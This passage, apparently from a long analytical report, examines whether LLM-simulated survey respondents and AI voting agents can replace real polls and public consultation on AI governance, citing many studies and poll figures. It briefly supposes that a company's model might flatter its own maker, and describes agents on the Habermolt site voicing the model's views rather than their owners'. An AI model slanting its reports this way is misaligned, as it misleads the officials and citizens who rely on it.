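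One could also compare polls about the pace of AI development, a topic many organisations have asked about. Fox News did so in January, Pew Research Center in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov in May (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked in late September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

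| 2026 poll | What is moving | Too fast (%) | Too slow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January, registered voters | The use of AI | 60 | 6 |
| Pew, 17–23 February | AI | 63 | 2 |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | AI advancement | 71 | 2 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | AI technology in the US | 64 | 8 |

We can't safely tell from these polls whether opinion moved after the resignation. Comparing Pew with AP-NORC suggests that it didn't, and comparing YouGov with AP-NORC suggests that fewer people were worried afterwards than before. The Pew comparison depends on how we treat unsure respondents. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did, whereas AP-NORC's three substantive answers add up to about 99 per cent. If we leave out Pew's unsure respondents, its figure becomes 63/84, or 75 per cent, and the apparent rise of 1 point becomes a fall of 11.

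The same problem affects comparisons of party opinion over time. When YouGov asked about pace again at the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. The wider gap could be the polarization pattern from Zaller's theory, with Republicans moving towards a president who opposes a slowdown, or it could equally come from differences in wording, answer options or how the two pollsters find respondents. Either pollster could settle this by repeating its own question.

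YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from 18–21 September. Its headline seems to contradict Quinnipiac's "little changed", but both could be right, because YouGov asked about the seriousness of AI's risks and Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives. Even a clear rise in YouGov's figures couldn't be attributed to the resignation alone, because other events may have contributed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe leaders of AI companies calling for a slowdown, Donald Trump pushing back, and data centres becoming an issue in the midterm campaigns.

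So these polls can't tell us whether Coxon's resignation changed anyone's mind about AI.

They also can't separate a change of mind from a change in attention. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters three months earlier, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If the September coverage persuaded people who already held this belief to treat it as urgent, the 6 per cent figure would rise and the 27 per cent figure would stay the same. A simulation that predicted a rise in the belief would then be wrong, even though the public had reacted strongly. Repeating both questions in late September, and asking people whether they had heard of the resignation, would have separated the two.

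### Whose lead would people follow?

A forecaster using a party-cue rule for AI would first have to decide what the cues are. In Ortutay and Sanders's account, the most visible disagreement is between company heads who want a slowdown and President Trump, who fears that China would gain from one, rather than simply between two party leaders. Trump's supporters don't all share his view, since more than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

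Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Similar shares of both parties' supporters wanted the government to make human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation high priorities. The two groups differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries.

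The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. Answers on AI regulation stood out as relatively unpolarised. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

A simulated Republican could therefore reasonably answer a question about suspending the hospital product in two ways, either following Trump's resistance to slowing AI down or sharing the worry of most Republican voters. If the model treats AI as an ordinary argument about business regulation, it will probably exaggerate the party divide, as simulated respondents have done on other issues. If party leaders take opposite sides on the incident, a divide could open within days, and a model that had learned the current consensus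 would miss it. Both predictions are inferences from how simulations have behaved elsewhere.

Company heads and scientists may matter as much as politicians, but polls about trust don't show how much influence they have. Quinnipiac found in September that only 24 per cent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. People might still listen when those leaders ask for limits on their own industry, because the request seems to go against the leaders' interests. An experiment could measure this influence by showing everyone the same proposal for a suspension and randomly varying who endorses it: Trump, a leading Democrat, a scientist, a company head or nobody. The differences in support would give the vendor an estimate of the effect of each type of endorser.

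A vendor without such figures would have to borrow them from other subjects. Barber and Pope's results for people with little political knowledge suggest that cues could strongly affect opinion about AI, since 53 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents in March said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. But the issues in that experiment, such as abortion and guns, had been party issues for decades, and the effect may be quite different on a subject where people don't usually think along party lines.

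Support for regulation in general also has very little room to grow. In September, 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, so an incident could add at most 14 points. Support for stricter measures has more room, as only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred that they slow down. The regulator's suspension would fall somewhere between these proposals, so the regulator wouldn't learn much from a high score on the first question.

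### People who haven't made up their minds

Many people have no firm view on AI that an incident could change. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March how AI would affect the government's effectiveness over the next ten years, 17 per cent weren't sure and another 28 per cent expected equal amounts of good and bad.

Past movement seems to have come largely from people like these. When concern rose by 14 points in Pew's series, the "equally both" group shrank by 10. When Quinnipiac's "more harm" answer rose by 11, the share with no opinion fell by 7. These are net changes, so they are consistent with people moving from those groups to the more negative answers but don't prove it.

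This is a problem for simulations that produce too few undecided respondents, as Verasight's first one did on zoning. Suppose that before the hospital incident 40 per cent of real people support a suspension, 30 per cent oppose it and 30 per cent don't know, and that afterwards a third of the undecided become supporters. Support rises by 10 points, to 50 per cent. A simulation with no undecided respondents but the right ratio of supporters to opponents would start at 40/70, or 57 per cent, and end at 50/80, or 63 per cent. It would show a rise of about 5 points, which would appear to come entirely from opponents changing sides, although no real opponent did.

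People's feelings about AI also vary with how much they say they know about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The second group was also the least excited, with 54 per cent not excited at all. Lack of knowledge was therefore associated more with indifference than with fear or enthusiasm. Studies of simulated citizens' opinions suggest that they resemble people who follow the subject closely. If so, they would probably start out more worried and more interested than the real public.

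### Wording can matter more than the event

Quinnipiac and Gallup asked nearly the same question within the same year, but 55 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose "more harm than good", compared with 39 per cent of Gallup's. Gallup also offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 per cent chose. It asked about society, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life. Whatever caused the 16-point difference, it is larger than any change over time in Pew's series.

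Questions about extinction vary even more. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned that it would. In September, Quinnipiac asked about the weaker claim that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and 73 per cent were concerned. A newspaper that compared the two results could wrongly report a 32-point surge after Coxon's resignation, and a language model that searched the web for recent polls could make the same mistake.

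Using identical wording with and without the news should remove most of this problem, as long as the wording has the same effect in both runs. It may not, because the hospital story could make people think of a dangerous agent instead of a chatbot when they read "AI product". The event would then have changed what the question means to them, and a simulation would have to predict that change as well.

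The vendor also can't learn much from past polls about how far to scale its predictions. Pew's six readings give five shifts, four of them 2 points or less, so any correction fitted to the series would depend almost entirely on the 2023 jump. A new question about suspending an AI product has no past shifts to use.

### Simulated answers to questions about AI

In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) simulated answers to three Pew surveys, including the November 2021 survey on AI and human enhancement. They had language models invent about 35,000 life stories by answering questions from an interview project. To simulate a respondent, they put one story in the prompt and asked the survey questions in order, keeping the persona's earlier answers in the prompt. They compared this method with short persona prompts, using the open model Llama-3.1-8B for both.

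Their first measure, like the one Gong and colleagues used, is a distance from the real answers, so lower is better. On the AI survey, the two kinds of short persona scored 0.277 and 0.180, the life stories scored between 0.139 and 0.148, and the human benchmark was 0.081. The life stories did better than the short personas but clearly worse than the human benchmark.

The second measure compares how answers to different questions are related. The human benchmark was 0.327, the short personas scored 1.229 and 1.475, and the life stories scored 1.026 or 1.352, depending on how the researchers matched personas to real people. One version of the life stories (1.352) therefore did worse than the better version of the short personas (1.229). On AI, as on other political subjects, it was easier to get close to the overall percentages than to reproduce how one person's opinions relate to each other.

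Llama-3.1-8B came out in 2024, more than two years after the survey, so its training text may have included reports of the results. The comparison covers a single moment, a year before ChatGPT, and does not test whether the personas would have followed the later jump in concern.

Models may also be more favourable to AI than people are. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built were more favourable to hiring algorithms than people were, but accepting a hiring tool is very different from opposing the suspension of a dangerous product. The result is a good reason to test for a pro-AI lean, but not enough to estimate its size.

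### When a company's own model reports on the company

If the developer of the hospital agent also makes the language model that the vendor uses, the simulated public's opinion of the developer would come from the developer's own model. Even if the developer rigged nothing, a model trained to be polite and balanced about its maker might give simulated citizens a milder view of the company than real people have, and nobody outside the company could inspect the training.

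Developers have a similar conflict of interest when they poll real people. 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a survey in which Anthropic questioned 51,993 Americans. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to govern what they build, and 71 per cent wanted regulation. Evidently, a company can publish unflattering results even when it has an interest in the answer. More importantly, an independent pollster can check the result by asking other people the same question, whereas repeating a simulation with the same model would only reproduce the model's bias.

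The obvious reply is to use several models, including open ones that outsiders can download, examine and rerun later without involving the developer. Some invented figures for the percentage of a simulated public that trusts a company illustrate what this would achieve.

| | Trust in company A | Trust in company B |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 34 | 26 |
| Company B's model | 25 | 35 |
| Open model | 25 | 26 |
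| Real poll | 15 | 16 |

Each company's model rates its own maker about 9 points higher than the other models do. Comparing the models exposes this favouritism, and the vendor could then leave out each model's rating of its own maker. But all three models also put trust about 10 points too high, which only a comparison with the real poll reveals. Models can share a bias because they learn from much of the same text. Open models aren't necessarily independent of the industry either, because Meta and Alibaba, which make two of the most widely used families, are AI companies with their own interest in how the public sees it.

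A constant bias would cancel out of a predicted shift, but a bias triggered by the news would distort it. If a vendor had asked Claude in September how Coxon's resignation affected trust in Anthropic, any special caution Claude has about its maker would have applied most strongly to the version of the prompt that contained the accusation, so the simulated fall in trust would have been too small. This is a conjecture, but a vendor could easily test it by running the same story with the real company's name and then with a rival's, on models from both companies and an open model.

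## Can a simulation replace public input into AI governance?

Suppose the regulator uses several models, so that no single developer's bias decides the result, and finds the answers plausible. It could then treat the simulated citizens' answers as the public's view of the suspension and consult nobody. This could be tempting even if the simulation is imperfect, because the realistic alternative before Friday may be no public input at all.

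### The case for replacement

Simulating public opinion is much faster and cheaper than asking people. The Global Dialogues run about every two months, whereas the vendor can deliver results overnight, and Sanders and colleagues paid about $18 for 56,000 simulated answers. At that price, the regulator could consult its simulated public before the suspension, after the company's response and before lifting the order.

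Real exercises also tend to reach a narrow set of people. Anthropic's, for example, admitted only people who already followed generative AI, while a simulated public can include people who never open a pollster's invitation. Officials can also ask it questions that they can't put to real people. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) gives trade secrets and harmful material as examples. Similarly, a regulator that polled people about an unannounced suspension would alert the company and its investors.

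Fraudulent responses can also distort public consultations. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) relays a press report about the British government's October 2023 consultation on vaping, which received 118,756 responses. According to a University of Edinburgh study, the health department identified 76 per cent of them as fraudulent, and almost all of the bots opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported the plans. If every fake response opposed the plans, including them would have put support at about 19 per cent.

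Online surveys that pay anyone who signs up have a similar problem. Pew Research Center calculates that a person running five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month. Many human participants also click through without reading, usually answering "yes" or "approve", and news organisations have had to retract stories as a result. Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) found that one of three screening methods, matching respondents to voter records, increased the error because it removed genuine people.

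But fraud is mainly a reason not to rely on surveys that anyone can join. Pew invites randomly selected addresses by post, so nobody can enrol themselves, and someone who had an AI answer Pew's surveys would earn only about $22 a month. Simulations depend on real surveys for training and correction, so a general decline in survey quality would eventually affect them too.

### Software that votes for its owner

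Some researchers want to give every citizen an AI agent that could vote on their behalf, an idea they call augmented democracy. In an ordinary election, voters have to accept a candidate's whole programme, including the parts they dislike. An agent that accurately represented a citizen's views could vote on each proposal separately, without the citizen having to read them all.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested how well models could predict such votes, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising state companies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices and personal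 details of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning.

The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 77 per cent of the time, and three others were right about 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also compared the models with a party rule that assumes left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the party rule can't help. A harder test would be to compare the models with a rule that predicts everyone will choose whichever proposal is more popular overall.

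Gudiño and colleagues then tested how well a few volunteers could stand in for all 267. They calculated a win rate for each proposal,

win rate = times chosen / times offered,

and measured how closely the win rates in a small sample matched those of the whole group. With a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, or about 13 people, the match was about 30 per cent, where 100 is perfect. It rose to about 75 per cent when models trained on those 13 people added predictions for about 50 more. With a quarter of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 points.

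This is good evidence that a model can get more out of a small amount of real input. It doesn't support dropping that input, because without training on real choices the models always picked whichever option came first. The researchers also didn't question the volunteers again after an event, so we can't tell whether the agents would have reflected any change in the volunteers' views.

Gudiño and colleagues conclude that language models aren't ready to run a full system of this kind. In some cases, a model gave the same answer less than 70 per cent of the time when the order of the two options changed. A later version of the study, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), still presents it as an early exploration. *One Person, One Bot* (2025), which develops its own model of AI agents for citizens, notes that the Brazilian work is far from creating real digital twins.

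Voters have shown little enthusiasm for the related idea of a single AI politician. An "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, in 2018, but only 516 in 2022.

### Uneven errors

An agent that is right 77 per cent of the time votes against its owner's wishes nearly one time in four. Many of these errors would cancel out if they were equally common on both sides of a question. But all six Brazilian models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for college-educated people than for others, even after the researchers balanced the training data.

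Uneven errors can reverse a result. Suppose 48 per cent of people support suspending the hospital product and 52 per cent oppose it. If agents vote correctly for 85 per cent of the supporters and 70 per cent of the opponents, the share of votes for a suspension is

0.48 × 0.85 + 0.52 × 0.30 = 0.56.

The public opposes the suspension, but its agents approve it by 56 per cent to 44.

Simulated polls are also less accurate for small groups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* says the company's first simulations came within four points of the overall result on familiar political questions, but were off by an average of 10 points for subgroups and by as much as 30 for the smallest. This undermines the claim that simulations can reach groups that surveys miss. Remote communities that are rarely online, for instance, contribute little to a model's training text.

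In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) found larger errors in South Korea. They gave GPT-6-sol the profiles of 640 Koreans and asked it eight questions about environmental and family policy. The simulated results for demographic groups were off by 29 points on average. The simulation correctly predicted which of two groups would be more favourable in 49 of 110 comparisons, no better than chance.

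A regulator can detect some of a simulation's failures without a real survey. Neumann and colleagues had models rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as average people. If the average rating is 2 on a six-point scale for men and 4 for women, the population's average must be somewhere between, so a rating of 5 for average people is inconsistent with the other two. On four divisive topics, only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt wording met this condition for at least 80 per cent of the claims. The test is strict when the ratings for men and women are nearly the same, because a little noise can push the population's average outside the range. But it is cheap to run, and the vendor could do it overnight with political parties instead of sexes.

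Morris and colleagues found that errors also tend to be larger when an answer depends on recent news. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fake Plastic Voters* that simulations often become unreliable during scandals, leadership changes and major policy shifts. This weakens speed as an argument for simulation, because the regulator badly needs fast input in the week of a scandal, when a simulation is hardest to trust. It hardly needs a simulation in a quiet month, since the last poll is probably still about right.

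ConsumerSim is the best counterexample, but it relied on recent survey answers, which a regulator that had replaced its surveys wouldn't have.

### What would a perfect prediction lack?

Suppose the vendor solves these problems, and its figures always match what a full poll would have found. Few people would agree to cancel an election because a model could predict every vote. Voting is part of how people give power to somebody, and until they vote, they are free to choose differently than predicted.

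The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several kinds of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A portrait or a map represents something by resembling it. A politician can represent people by being authorised to act for them, or by having to answer to them afterwards. A perfect simulation would resemble the public, but the public wouldn't have authorised it and couldn't remove it.

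*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) raises a related objection, distinguishing people who take part in a decision from people whose behaviour officials merely model. A patient at a real consultation might say that nobody can rebook because the clinic's phone line has been dead since Monday. A simulated patient only answers the regulator's questions, and the regulator wouldn't know to ask about the phone line.

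Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that affected communities help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds a simulation. Those communities should also see the results in plain language and have a formal way to contest them. The official record should name who made each important choice, and the organisation that commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation. Otherwise the developer, the client and the official can each blame the others for a bad decision, and the people it harms may have nobody to challenge in court.

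Defenders of simulation can correctly reply that ordinary polls don't authorise anything either. The 1,000 people in a poll have no mandate from everyone else, and the regulator can ignore them. The regulator gets its power to suspend a product from the law, and must answer to courts and elected politicians whichever kind of evidence it uses. If it treats a perfect simulation only as evidence of what people think, it loses little authority that a poll would have given it.

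It would give up much more by replacing a process that has legal or political standing. Black, a Welsh councillor, notes that British councils and governments have to consult on policy changes to avoid legal challenges. A simulated consultation presumably wouldn't satisfy that duty.

Even an ordinary poll has advantages that a perfect simulation would lack. Respondents know they are giving their opinion, and they can refuse. Kennedy of Pew Research Center adds that polls give people a voice and let leaders learn what hardships people face. The regulator would also have to keep polling real people to know whether the simulation was still perfect.

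### Agents that real people have chosen

An AI representative avoids part of the problem of authorisation, because its owner has chosen to use it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where people are represented by AI agents. An agent interviews its owner and keeps a written memory of the answers. It can then join discussions without asking its owner, write an opinion on the owner's behalf, propose joint statements and rank other agents' statements. The site combines the rankings to choose a winning statement. Owners can correct anything their agents have written.

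At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, but a right to correct an agent does little for accountability if hardly anyone checks its opinions.

The agents often seem to express the model's views more than their owners'. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its owner about the topic, although Low and colleagues had only 33 such opinions to compare. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions.

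A sudden event would make this worse. After the hospital story, an agent would still vote based on what its owner had said in an earlier interview, possibly months before. When an owner edits an opinion, the edit doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented them or they had changed their mind, which is the shift the regulator wants to measure.

### Opinions that people haven't formed yet

A poll on Friday would measure people's first reactions. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies try to find out what people think after they have heard evidence from both sides and talked it over. On a question as new as suspending an AI agent, people may not have a considered opinion until they have that discussion. A model could still predict that opinion in principle, as models can predict the results of some experiments before anyone runs them.

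In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this with America in One Room, a 2019 event with 526 registered voters. The voters answered a survey, read balanced briefings on five policy areas, held discussions, heard from competing experts and answered the survey again. Wali and Tayyab created personas from the participants' party and 12 other traits, then compared the personas' answers with and without the briefings. Five questions measured how people saw supporters of the opposing party, such as whether those supporters were thinking clearly.

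| | Change in hostility, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

An official who relied on GPT-5.1 would have concluded that balanced information makes people more hostile to the other party, and one who relied on Gemini would have overestimated the information's benefits more than sixfold. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, reversing the real direction of opinion change on 12 of 47 questions, compared with 4 of the 5 about the other party.

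Part of the simulated change did not depend on the briefings' content. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility still fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models received only the briefings, while the people talked to each other and to experts as well.

Jang and colleagues included the discussion and used newer models. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, the researchers created 498 agents with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming, leaving out anyone who didn't choose a side.

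| | At the start | After the information | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 |
| GPT-6-luna | 70 | 63 | 45 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89 | 61 | 43 |
| Range across all six models | 29–89 | 34–63 | 31–49 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but the simulations with all six models ended with a majority for halting it, even though every model stated the real outcome correctly when the researchers asked directly. The agents had a much more limited version of the real session, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators. The figures also leave out undecided people, so they don't show how many participants made up their minds during the discussion.

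The simulated discussion also had less influence than it appeared to. When agents in a control condition took their turns without seeing what the others had written, the final results were within 9 points of those from the debates. The researchers also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied its source. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source. When the researchers presented it as something the agent had written earlier, 81 to 93 per cent changed sides.

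None of this is visible in the transcripts. In other debates from the same study, agents were respectful, replied to each other and often changed their minds. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to collect arguments for real people to consider, rather than to predict what the public would decide.

### Simulated focus groups

A focus group is a small, guided discussion that shows how people talk about an issue, and political parties use them often. Novelli and colleagues argue that whether a party could use a simulated one depends mainly on its purpose. If the party wants to learn how voters form and justify their views in conversation, the group should always consist of real people. If it only wants to compare messages it has already drafted, a simulation may be enough, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

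In the hospital case, the regulator could safely use simple persona prompts to narrow twenty draft explanations of a suspension down to five for an internal meeting. To choose the explanation for its website, it should use simulated people grounded in real data and preferably check the results with a few real people. For a decision as serious as the suspension itself, Novelli and colleagues would let a simulation suggest what to test next but require evidence from real people before anyone acted. These rules are based on reasoning rather than an experiment, and they draw on earlier studies in which simulated participants repeated themselves and quickly ran out of new points.

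Novelli and colleagues also worry that organisations that routinely use simulations will get worse at interpreting real focus groups. If a simulated group takes hours and a real one takes weeks, staff under pressure will keep choosing the simulation. Over several campaigns, they lose practice at recognising polite agreement or a meaningful silence, and they can't recover that skill in the middle of a crisis. Novelli and colleagues accept that an organisation with no tradition of listening to focus groups might be better off with a simulation than with nothing.

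### When a simulated poll becomes a cue

A simulated result can also change the opinion it is supposed to measure. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor of information studies whom Karpas interviewed, worries that leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then reflect the answer back to the public.

Suppose 50 per cent of people support a suspension, and a vendor publishes a simulated figure of 60 per cent. If people move a tenth of the way towards the published figure, support rises to 51 per cent and the simulation's error falls from 10 points to 9, although the simulation hasn't improved. A second vendor's model then finds the published figure online and raises its own estimate, much as Verasight's simulated respondents followed a national estimate in their prompts. Politicians see two polls that agree and start to speak more favourably about a suspension, which persuades some of their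 supporters.

The one-tenth figure is invented, and Stromer-Galley's concern is an expert's judgement rather than a measured effect. Real polls can influence opinion in the same way, but their figures come from people's actual answers.

A more accurate simulation would reduce this risk but increase the risk of manipulation. Luo and colleagues point out that a tool for anticipating people's reactions can also help to manipulate them. The developer of the hospital agent could test 500 versions of an apology on a simulated public and publish the one that reduced support for a suspension the most.

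### Choosing the result

Bots can't flood a simulated consultation as they flooded the one on vaping, but whoever commissions it has a lot of control over the outcome. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol the same questions with different amounts of information about who it should answer as. The table shows the percentage who put climate adaptation, such as flood defences, ahead of the energy transition, and the percentage who put renewable energy technology ahead of recycling technology.

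| Information in the prompt | Adaptation first | Renewables first |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1 | 100 |
| "Korean citizen" | 19 | 100 |
| Demographic details | 89 | 76 |
| Demographic details and a life story | 97 | 12 |
| Real survey | 70 | 51 |

A ministry could use these results to claim nearly unanimous support for either side of both questions. Initial support for resuming the Korean reactors also varied by model, from 29 to 89 per cent across the six. Changes meant to improve a simulation can also shift its results. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, a more advanced set-up was off by 11.3 points on attitudes to immigration.

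A client can get a misleading result from simulated polls without anyone falsifying data. Suppose a vendor tries 20 reasonable set-ups whose results scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest result will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations, or 9 points, above the truth, and the lowest will be about 9 points below it. If the public is evenly split, the client could report either 59 or 41 per cent support. Novelli and colleagues call this "results shopping". Clients can do it with real polls too, but running 20 of them would cost a lot of money and take weeks.

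### Who has tried it?

The best-documented exercises in public input on AI, run by Anthropic, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, still start with real people. Luo and colleagues expect policymakers to adopt simulations slowly, partly because elected officials could lose support if they appeared to leave a decision to a model that nobody can explain. They see this delay as an opportunity to agree on rules before bad practices become standard.

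## How can simulations and real surveys be combined?

The regulator can also pay to interview some real citizens, and use their answers to estimate how far off the simulated answers are.

### Correcting the simulation

Suppose the vendor takes 100,000 anonymous census records and uses each person's age, education and other details to predict how likely they are to support a suspension. The average prediction is 62 per cent. A pollster then interviews 500 real people, and the vendor makes predictions for them in the same way, without seeing their answers. It predicts 63 per cent support, but only 54 per cent of the 500 support a suspension. The simulation seems to be 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9, or 53 per cent.

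This method is known as prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for many kinds of statistics, building on a tool survey statisticians call the difference estimator. For a share, the formula is

corrected share = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)).

N is the number of census records, and X̃ⱼ is what the vendor knows about person j. The simulation f turns that information into a probability that the person supports a suspension. In the survey, n is the number of people interviewed, Xᵢ is the same kind of information about interviewee i, and Yᵢ is 1 if that person supports a suspension and 0 otherwise. The average on the right is the correction. A simulation that is 9 points too high for everyone adds 9 points to the left-hand average and subtracts 9 from the correction, so the bias cancels.

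The method therefore works even if the model is biased, but the interviewees and the census records must represent the same population, and the vendor must not use the interviewees' answers to build the simulation.

The standard error of the corrected share is

√(Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n),

where Var means variance. With 100,000 records, the part with N is tiny. What matters is how much real answers vary around the predictions. If well-calibrated predictions explain a proportion R² of the variation in people's answers, n interviews are about as precise as n/(1 − R²) interviews without a simulation. With an R² of 0.10, the 500 interviews become worth 556, and the standard error falls from 2.2 to 2.1 points. With an R² of 0.40, they become worth 833.

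A simulation that predicted a 53 per cent chance of support for every person would add nothing, even if 53 per cent were exactly right, because it wouldn't help to tell supporters from opponents. One that answered yes or no at random would raise the standard error to 3.2 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the predictions according to their quality. In effect, it multiplies them by a number λ between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. If the predictions are useless, λ is near 0, which leaves the ordinary poll result. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes the same kind of tuning for simulated surveys.

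The gains so far are modest. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. When estimating averages, using conventional statistical models trained on survey answers was equivalent to adding about 7 to 12 per cent more respondents. Language models added less, and the gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health. At best, the regulator's 500 interviews would gain the equivalent of 35 to 60 more.

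### What is a simulated respondent worth?

A simulation that can't tell people apart may still give a good estimate of the overall percentages. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how many real interviews such an estimate could save. Their calculation uses two quantities. V is how much one randomly chosen person's answer varies, averaged over many questions. For a single question with answer shares θ₁, θ₂ and so on, it is

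V = θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂) + …

G is the simulation's average squared error, added up over the answer options. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, so a simulation with error G is as accurate as

r = V/G

random people. If the public splits 60 to 40, V is 0.48. A model that typically misses by 10 points, for example by predicting 70 to 30, has a G of 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, and is worth 24 interviews.

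The researchers tested sixteen models on 961 older questions from seven survey programmes, and on 250 questions that nine pollsters asked between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after every model's training had ended. They also used five weekly reports of a US poll by *The Economist* and YouGov to test the effect of including real results in the prompt. None of the models could search the web.

| Source of the estimate | Worth in interviews |
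|---|---|
| One model, older questions | 6 to 23 |
| All sixteen models combined, older questions | 25 |
| One model, new questions | 7 to 49 |
| All sixteen models combined, new questions | 50 |
| Best model, weekly poll | 31 |
| Same, given results for three other questions | 39 |
| Same, given results for half the survey | 51 |
| Overall result used as the estimate for every subgroup | 15 |
| Best model, subgroups | 27 |
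| Same, given the overall result | 163 |

Each subgroup figure counts interviews with members of that subgroup. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better, so the higher scores on new questions don't mean that models predict future opinion more accurately than past opinion.

A simulation worth 49 interviews would nearly double the effective sample size of a 50-person pilot but barely improve a poll of 1,000. It could even make the larger poll less accurate if the vendor counted each simulated person as a real one. By the researchers' formula, giving equal weight to 1,000 real answers and 1,000 simulated ones produces an estimate worth only about 187 interviews, because half of the estimate comes from the simulation, which has a much larger error. The simulation should be weighted as 49 interviews, however many people the vendor simulates.

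These are averages, and the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error on the older surveys. The regulator can't tell in advance whether its question is one of those. Agreement between models wouldn't reassure it much either, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

Real answers from the same survey helped much more than extra models, while recent results from other pollsters hardly helped. Part of the gain from same-survey answers may come from learning that pollster's quirks, which would bring predictions closer to the poll's results but not to actual public opinion.

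### Why a shift needs fresh interviews

For questions that the weekly poll repeated, usually after about 12 days, reusing the earlier result was as informative as 286 interviews. This no-change baseline easily beat every model working without the earlier result. When six models had the earlier result and predicted the next one, the best was as informative as 390 interviews, about a third more than the baseline. The other five models' differences from the baseline could be due to chance. The best model changed the earlier figures by less than a point on average, so this is encouraging evidence about ordinary weeks but little evidence about a crisis.

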